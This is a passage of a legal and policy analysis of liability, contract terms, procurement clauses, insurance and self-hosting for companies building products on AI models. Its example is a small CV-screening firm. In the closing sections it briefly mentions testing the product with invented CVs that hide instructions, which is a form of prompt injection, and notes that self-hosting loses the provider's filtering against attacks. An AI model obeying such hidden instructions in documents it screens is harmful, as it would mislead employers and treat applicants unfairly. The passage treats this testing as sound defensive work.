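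Applicants still have rights under discrimination law, usually against the employer. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims of discrimination in recruitment, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

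That reply is a convincing case against more safety rules, but it does not address compensation. The AI Act lets authorities fine the CV-screening company and the model provider but gives a rejected applicant no right to damages from either.

### What American courts have decided

American courts disagree about whether software is a product, partly because product liability is mostly state law. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the developer of a tool that courts used to assess defendants' risk, after a released defendant allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the tool was not a product under New Jersey law because it was neither tangible nor comparable to a tangible object, and because its developer did not distribute it commercially.

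In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a companion chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product where her claims concerned its design, such as its failure to verify users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. The judge also let her pursue claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury decided the claims.

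The ruling matters to model providers, but their liability depends on how closely they work with a customer. American courts commonly hold a component maker liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker was substantially involved in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. A provider whose engineers help design a medical chatbot is much more exposed on the second ground than one that only sells API access. This could discourage providers from giving customers the technical help they need.

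Discrimination law gives applicants another way to sue a supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let an applicant sue a maker of recruitment software on the theory that employers had made it their agent by delegating part of their hiring to it. The CV-screening company could face the same claim. The company's model provider is harder to sue on this theory, because employers have delegated nothing to it directly and may not know its name.

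### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would create a federal product liability law for AI. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed its status as "Introduced" in late August 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

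The bill covers much more than the EU Directive because it defines harm to include financial and reputational injury. A rejected applicant could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The CV-screening company and its model provider would probably both be developers, since each designs an AI system. The company would also be a deployer of the provider's model, and the employer would be a deployer of the CV software.

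Under the bill, a developer's contract with a deployer could not waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm the product causes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's arbitration clauses would be hard to enforce in such cases. It is less clear whether the liability cap would be enforceable, because the bill does not define an unreasonable limit. A cap of $120,000 on a $3.4 million loss looks unreasonable, but a provider could reply that businesses routinely agree to such caps.

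The bill does not mention indemnities that customers give to developers. The CV-screening company could argue that requiring it to repay everything OpenAI owes an applicant unreasonably limits OpenAI's liability. OpenAI would answer that the applicant still receives the full amount and that the indemnity changes only how the two companies divide the payment. Congress could settle this with one sentence, which would probably help small developers more than the rest of the section.

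The company might not be able to sue under the new law either. Although the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses, it lists only individuals, classes of individuals and government lawyers as possible plaintiffs. The limits on contract terms could still help the company with a claim under state law.

Deployers would get considerable protection. A court would have to dismiss an employer from the case if the developer was a party and could pay, unless the employer had substantially modified the software or intentionally misused it. If the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach, the employer could be liable in its place. An employer that bought from a company of 40 people would therefore have a strong reason to check whether the company could pay a judgment.

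### Voiding terms and penalising their use

Newman and Sawicki want legislators to void a wider range of one-sided terms. They doubt that better notices would help, and warn that a formal consent procedure could make harsh terms easier to enforce. They think that banning one clause at a time achieves little. Users who regained the right to bring a class action, for example, could still face a low cap on damages and have to sue in the provider's home state.

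Newman and Sawicki base their case for adding penalties partly on employment contracts. Since 1872, California has voided clauses that stop employees from joining competitors, yet employers kept using them, and research that Newman and Sawicki cite found that unenforceable clauses still affected workers' behaviour. They suggest penalties including fines and a presumption that the provider is liable, especially for providers that combine several one-sided terms.

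These proposals were designed for ordinary users, and banning every liability cap in business contracts would go too far. A recruitment company can reasonably accept a limit on what it recovers when the model is unavailable for a day. The case for voiding an indemnity is much stronger when it covers harm that a court has attributed to the provider. If a court ordered OpenAI to pay part of the applicants' compensation, OpenAI could not then pass that cost on to its customer.

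A short list of forbidden clauses, with a fine for each, would be easier to follow and enforce than penalties for using too many harsh terms. Under the second approach, legislators would have to decide which combinations were unacceptable, and a provider may offset a strict clause with a concession elsewhere, as OpenAI does when it lifts its liability cap for gross negligence.

### Whether stricter liability would backfire

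Providers would probably raise their prices if they could no longer pass on these claims. Suppose a provider served 1,000 companies like the one in Munich, and errors in its model injured four patients a year at a cost of €200,000 each. The average cost would be €800 per customer, or 1.6% of the Munich company's bill. Customers already bear some of this cost when they compensate patients themselves, so their total expenses would rise by less. But the true injury rate could be far higher, and the first report on the Directive's costs and benefits is not due until December 2030.

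Some providers may prefer to leave risky sectors. Google already bans clinical use of the Gemini API, and other providers could do the same. A ban would not fully protect them under the Directive, because courts consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, including some kinds of misuse. A provider that knows hospitals are ignoring its ban has a reason to enforce it. Enforcement is good for patients if the model is unsuitable. But if the chatbot catches ten dangerous drug combinations for every one it misses, withdrawing it could injure more people than it protects, and the provider's liability would not reflect the injuries the chatbot had prevented.

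Downstream firms might also take less care if the provider has to pay. The Directive largely avoids this problem because the Munich company remains liable to the patient for the whole product, which gives it a strong reason to test it. The AI LEAD Act is more vulnerable because an employer whose recruiters approved every ranking unread could be dismissed from an applicant's lawsuit, as long as the developer could pay and the carelessness did not count as intentional misuse. Discrimination law would still give the employer a reason to supervise its recruiters, but the bill would be better if it also made careless deployers pay for their share of the harm.

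## Bargaining, procurement clauses, insurance and self-hosting

Until December 2027, when the AI Act will require written agreements, the CV-screening company has to get most of what it needs by asking for it, and how much it gets depends heavily on how much it spends. It can also copy clauses that public buyers have written, insure against part of the loss, or run a model itself.

### What larger customers obtain

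A special contract costs the provider about as much for a small customer as for a large one. If its lawyers spend 40 hours on a customer's changes at $500 an hour, the $20,000 cost is a sixth of the CV-screening company's annual bill but only 0.2% of a bank's $10 million. The provider must also keep track of every special promise for as long as it lasts. It may therefore refuse a small customer's request because of the cost, even if it considers the request reasonable.

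Anthropic and a customer can change any part of its public June 2025 terms by signing a written amendment. Anthropic also sells to US government bodies through a reseller, Carahsoft, and the undated terms for those sales show what it has accepted from a buyer with more bargaining power.

| Subject | Public terms, June 2025 | Government reseller terms, undated |
|---|---|---|
| New usage policy | Takes effect after 30 days | Normally waits until the current order ends |
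| New service-specific terms | Take effect after 30 days | Apply to new orders and new features only |
| Model card | No promise | Services "have been developed and are intended to operate" in line with it |
| Security | No warranty in the main terms | Overall security will not materially decrease during the order |
| Customer's indemnity | Applies | Does not apply to federal bodies that the law bars from open-ended spending promises |
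| Exceptions to the liability limits | Indemnities | Indemnities, fraud, and injury or death from gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Ending the contract for a breach | Customer has 30 days to fix it | Immediate on notice, where the law permits |

The model-card warranty is the most interesting concession, because the public terms leave model cards outside the contract. It is weaker than it looks, since a customer would have to show that Anthropic had not developed the service, or did not intend it to operate, as the card describes. A model that misbehaves despite Anthropic's intentions may not breach the warranty. Still, a card reporting a bias test that Anthropic never ran would be a much bigger problem for Anthropic under these terms than under the public ones.

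A customer can also lose the protection of the fixed usage policy before the order ends. If the customer buys more services during the order, the new policy applies at once. Changes required by law also take effect immediately. The terms fix only the documents, and the warranty and termination clauses contain no promise to keep a particular version of the model available.

xAI's April 2025 agreement gives a customer another opening, because an order form prevails over the agreement if it expressly says so. The CV-screening company would need that. xAI requires customers to evaluate the accuracy of outputs but forbids them to use tools to "benchmark" its services, and a bias test that sends thousands of CVs through the API looks a lot like a benchmark. One sentence in the order form could settle the matter.

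Palazzolo reports in *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* that large customers have been renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers. The reported disputes are about money. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic as taking a hard line on discounts and OpenAI as more flexible. According to managers at three software firms that buy from both, cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Anthropic ends the discount once a customer reaches the usage limit in its contract, and the customer then has to renegotiate or pay more.

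Three firms are weak evidence, and private contracts may contain safety terms that nobody has reported. But renewal is when a customer has something to trade. A bank that gave up one percentage point of its discount on $10 million would in effect pay $100,000 for better test results. The CV-screening company could offer $1,200 or a promise to stay for two years.

### A powerful buyer that did not get its terms

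The US defence department, now called the Department of War, had far more to offer, but Anthropic still refused its terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its chronology from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it declined on 26 February.

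Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order left the department free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats this as the central point, that a customer and a supplier may each refuse the other's terms. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is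 Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought the court would probably agree to do so.

In the dispute, even a buyer with a military budget could not make Anthropic drop a rule it cared about, so the CV-screening company probably could not either. But that rule was a limit on use, which Anthropic defended on principle. The company may have more success asking whether a model has been tested in German, because a provider is unlikely to object to answering on principle.

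The dispute also shows that a strong buyer may not bargain for what smaller customers need, since the department wanted fewer restrictions. If other large buyers mainly want lower prices or wider permission, their success will not produce additional test results.

Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas, who was in the majority, on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Smaller firms, such as a recruitment company whose provider can suspend it, have the same dependence with lower stakes. A firm that had built Claude into software for the department's own systems faced having to switch models for reasons unrelated to its product. However, Lin blocked a wider order that would have barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

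### Buying through a cloud company or a reseller

A firm too small to negotiate with a model provider may have more success negotiating with its cloud company, where it might already have an account manager and a signed agreement. It then needs to know which company has promised what.

| Route | Whose terms apply | Against whom the company has its main contract claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct from OpenAI or Anthropic | The provider's | The provider |
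| OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft's | Microsoft |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Google's | Google, which also trained the model |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic's and AWS's | Anthropic for the model, AWS for the platform |
| Qwen on Amazon Bedrock | AWS's and Alibaba's licence | AWS |

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the firm that provides a model to supply information about it, even if another firm sells access to the model. A company that uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft should normally send its request for documentation to OpenAI and copy in Microsoft, which may have a better contact there. Under its contract with Microsoft, which did not train the model, the company can enforce only what Microsoft has promised.

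Buying through an intermediary can bring advantages, such as the minimum model lifetimes that Microsoft has offered, but it can also add ways to lose access. Under the Carahsoft terms, Anthropic may cut off a customer immediately if the reseller fails to pay Anthropic, even if the customer has paid the reseller in full. The liability cap also depends on what the reseller paid Anthropic. If a reseller kept 10% of the CV-screening company's $120,000, the cap would fall to $108,000.

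Before signing with an intermediary, the company should ask for a promise to forward any notice from the model provider within a few days, and for the right to keep buying directly from the provider if the intermediary drops out. Anthropic's reseller terms expressly disclaim any duty to keep serving the customer directly.

### Clauses written for public buyers

The most detailed clause available to copy comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies. Industry strongly resisted the first draft, issued in March 2026. The final version includes some of the changes that companies requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*) and took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing rules so that agencies could use it before the formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition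 policy for new contracts*).

The clause covers contracts in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. If a federal agency bought the CV software, the company would be the contractor. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, notes that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking. The contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that develop, deploy or operate the model, and must report a material violation within 72 hours.

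*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes the provisions on model changes and testing. Before retiring or replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor alongside the old version, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if minor. Within seven days of identifying a change that materially degrades performance or truthfulness or weakens safeguards, the contractor must describe the change, its purpose, how it was evaluated and the harm found. The agency may run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its staff use it.

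Europe has its own model contractual clauses for public organisations that buy AI. An expert group supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. They are voluntary and have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version closely follows the AI Act's high-risk requirements, so a supplier that signs it promises its customer roughly what the Act will require anyway.

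| Information need | GSA clause, October 2026 | EU model clauses for high-risk systems, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Known limits | Partly: guidance and documentation | Yes, in the instructions for use |
| Test results | Partly: the harm found when a change makes the model worse | Yes, for the finished system |
| Data provenance | Not among the rights that Zava and Wiley describe | Yes, for the supplier's data sets |
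| Notice of changes | Yes, but only "reasonable efforts" before a replacement | Partly: updated documentation |
| Notice of incidents | Partly: violations of the clause itself | Partly: defects that need correction |
| Version records | Partly: a summary of which model handled a task, if the system records it | Partly: automatic logs |
| Right to test | Yes, on the live system | Yes, through audits |

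Neither set covers the need that is cheapest to meet, a warning that another customer has run into trouble.

Zava recommends that private buyers copy the structure of the GSA clause. This is good advice because the structure combines notice of a model's retirement with access to its replacement, and a customer that knows the retirement date but cannot call the new model cannot start testing. Zava cites Anthropic's announcement on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. A month of parallel access within that period would be enough for the CV-screening company's own tests, which take two weeks, but not for the outside audit and the employers' review that follow.

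The weak point is the exception for contractors that do not control the model. They only have to pass on the provider's notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor model when it becomes available. Most companies that sell software built on someone else's model fall under this exception. It is fair, since they cannot promise what they don't control, but it weakens the agency's strongest rights when the agency buys from such a company.

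The European clauses create the opposite problem because they bind the supplier of the finished system. A city that bought the CV software on these terms could demand documentation and audits from the company, but the company's contract with its model provider would not change. Before agreeing, the company would have to compare each promise to the city with what the provider has promised the company. Where the provider has promised less, the company would have to limit its promise to its own product or first get what is missing from the provider.

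A public customer can also strengthen the company's bargaining position. When a federal agency's clause has to reach the model provider, the provider must accept it or lose the sale. Providers that want government business have a reason to prepare one addendum that satisfies the clause, and once it exists, offering it to private customers is easier.

### Insurance

Insurance could pay the part of a loss that the provider's liability cap leaves to the company, $3.28 million in the earlier example, but ordinary policies are becoming less reliable. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. General liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and certain other harms such as defamation, so these exclusions matter more to a medical chatbot than to the CV software. In 2025, the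 insurer W. R. Berkley introduced a broader exclusion, meant for professional liability and directors' policies, that applies to almost any claim connected with the use of AI.

A recruitment software company would normally rely on professional liability cover. If its insurer added a clause like Berkley's at renewal, the company could keep paying its premium but have no cover for its only product. It should ask its broker in writing whether the policy would pay if rejected applicants proved that the language model in its software discriminated against them. Employers need to ask the same about their employment practices insurance.

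Insurers have serious reason to be cautious because one faulty model version could bring claims from many policyholders at once, and spreading risk across customers works only if their losses do not all occur together.

Some insurers offer specialist cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that can pay when a model performs worse than it did at the start. AIUC, a start-up, combines insurance with its own safety standard and repeated testing. Before offering terms, such insurers want to see what the AI does, how the firm seeking cover tested it, who reviews its outputs, and how the firm would notice a decline in performance.

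A policy triggered by a decline in performance would help if a new model version made the rankings worse, but it may pay nothing for a bias that was there from the first day. A forced change of model could also make it harder to compare performance before and after, because the insurer measured the old model.

Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance each year of a $3.4 million claim. The expected cost is $34,000 a year, and with expenses and profit the premium might be $50,000, more than 40% of what the company pays for the model. If good testing halved the risk, the expected cost would fall to $17,000. If the insurer passed on the saving, the company would have a financial reason to test, which the provider's contract does not give it.

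The insurer might also press the provider to cooperate. After paying a claim, it can usually pursue others who were responsible, but only with the rights the company had, so the provider's liability cap limits the insurer too. An insurer with many customers on one model has more influence than any one of them. It would also see claims from all of them and could use one customer's claim to warn the others. No model provider has promised to do this, and insurers may not do so either. Insurance alone does not inform anyone, and it helps a rejected applicant mainly by enabling a company of 40 people to pay a claim.

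### Running an open-weight model

The company could also run downloaded weights instead of relying on a provider's API, which would free it from forced changes and suspensions. It could keep the old version next to the new one for as long as an audit takes. If it also kept the serving software and settings, it could still reproduce a disputed ranking years later. It could test hidden instructions on its own CVs without asking whether that bypasses someone's safeguards, although it should check the licence for restrictions on use.

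Engineering time is the main expense of self-hosting. If the model needs five seconds for each of 500,000 CVs a year, it runs for about 694 hours, which costs about $7,000 at $10 an hour. Half the time of an engineer who costs $150,000 a year adds $75,000. The total of $82,000 is below the current bill of $120,000, but it leaves out backup capacity, security work and the possibility that the open model is worse at the job.

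The company also loses its supplier, and with it any warranty, support and perhaps the Article 53 documentation. If attackers find a trick that works on the model, no provider will spot it in traffic from many customers and add a filter. As with a pinned version, old faults stay until the company replaces the model. If the model injures someone, there may be no other solvent company to share the cost.

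Adapting the model brings further duties. The company currently trains no models, so it can argue that the AI Act's data rules cover only its test data. If it trained the downloaded model further on employers' past hiring decisions, it would lose that argument and could teach the model the preferences those employers were trying to remove. It would be unlikely to become a provider of a general-purpose model, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally reserve that status for firms whose changes use more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

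Public procurement rules have had trouble with models that have no supplier. PSC (2026), a group that represents government contractors, told GSA that the duties it wanted contractors to pass on were unworkable for developers of open-weight models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The final clause does not require contractors to pass on its origin and foreign-control requirements for open-source components and fully open models. Wiley lists open-weight models, whose training code and data are not public, as a separate category, so a firm that sells an agency software built on one should ask which rules apply.

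For the CV-screening company, self-hosting meets two of the seven needs well, version records and the right to test, and largely removes the problem of unannounced changes. It does not help with known limits, test results, data provenance or incidents. It suits a company with good engineers and a narrow task that it can test thoroughly. A company without these would probably be safer with a hosted model and a rehearsed plan for switching to another. Renting an open-weight model from a host is a compromise. The host can also withdraw the model, but the company can then run the same weights elsewhere.

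### What the CV-screening company should ask for

A company of 40 people might get a one-page addendum, but it will not get a new contract. These requests are ranked by how much each would improve safety and how likely a provider is to agree.

| Request | Value to safety | Chance | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permission to test its own product with invented CVs, including hidden instructions, and to let an auditor do so | High | Good | Costs the provider almost nothing |
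| 2. Ten weeks' notice before a model is retired or its name redirected, with both versions available | High | Fair | OpenAI and Mistral already state longer periods in their documentation |
| 3. Existing test results and known limits relevant to hiring, which employers and their auditors may see | High | Fair, better from December 2027 | The provider need not run new tests, and the AI Act will soon require an agreement |
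| 4. The exact model version in every response | Medium | Fair | Providers already have the information |
| 5. A prompt warning when the provider learns of a serious defect that affects hiring uses | High | Low | Creates a continuing duty and possible liability |
| 6. A usage policy that stays fixed for the year, except for legal changes and urgent safety rules | Medium | Low without a signed order | Anthropic gives government buyers something similar |
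| 7. A much higher liability cap for defects that the provider knew about and did not disclose | Medium | Very low | Puts an open-ended cost on the provider |

The provider does not promise that the rankings will be fair, because no provider could responsibly promise that about software it has not seen. The company has to make that promise for its own product, based on its own tests.

The company could improve its chances by asking jointly with similar companies. Fifty recruitment companies of its size together spend $6 million a year, enough to justify a provider's legal costs, and they all need the same addendum. A trade association could negotiate it, as long as members do not use the talks to exchange their own prices and plans.

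The company can make the first request without a contract negotiation, by describing the test in an email to the provider's support or safety team and asking for written confirmation that it is allowed. If the provider refuses, the company should keep the refusal with its risk management records, because an authority may later ask why nobody tried the attack.
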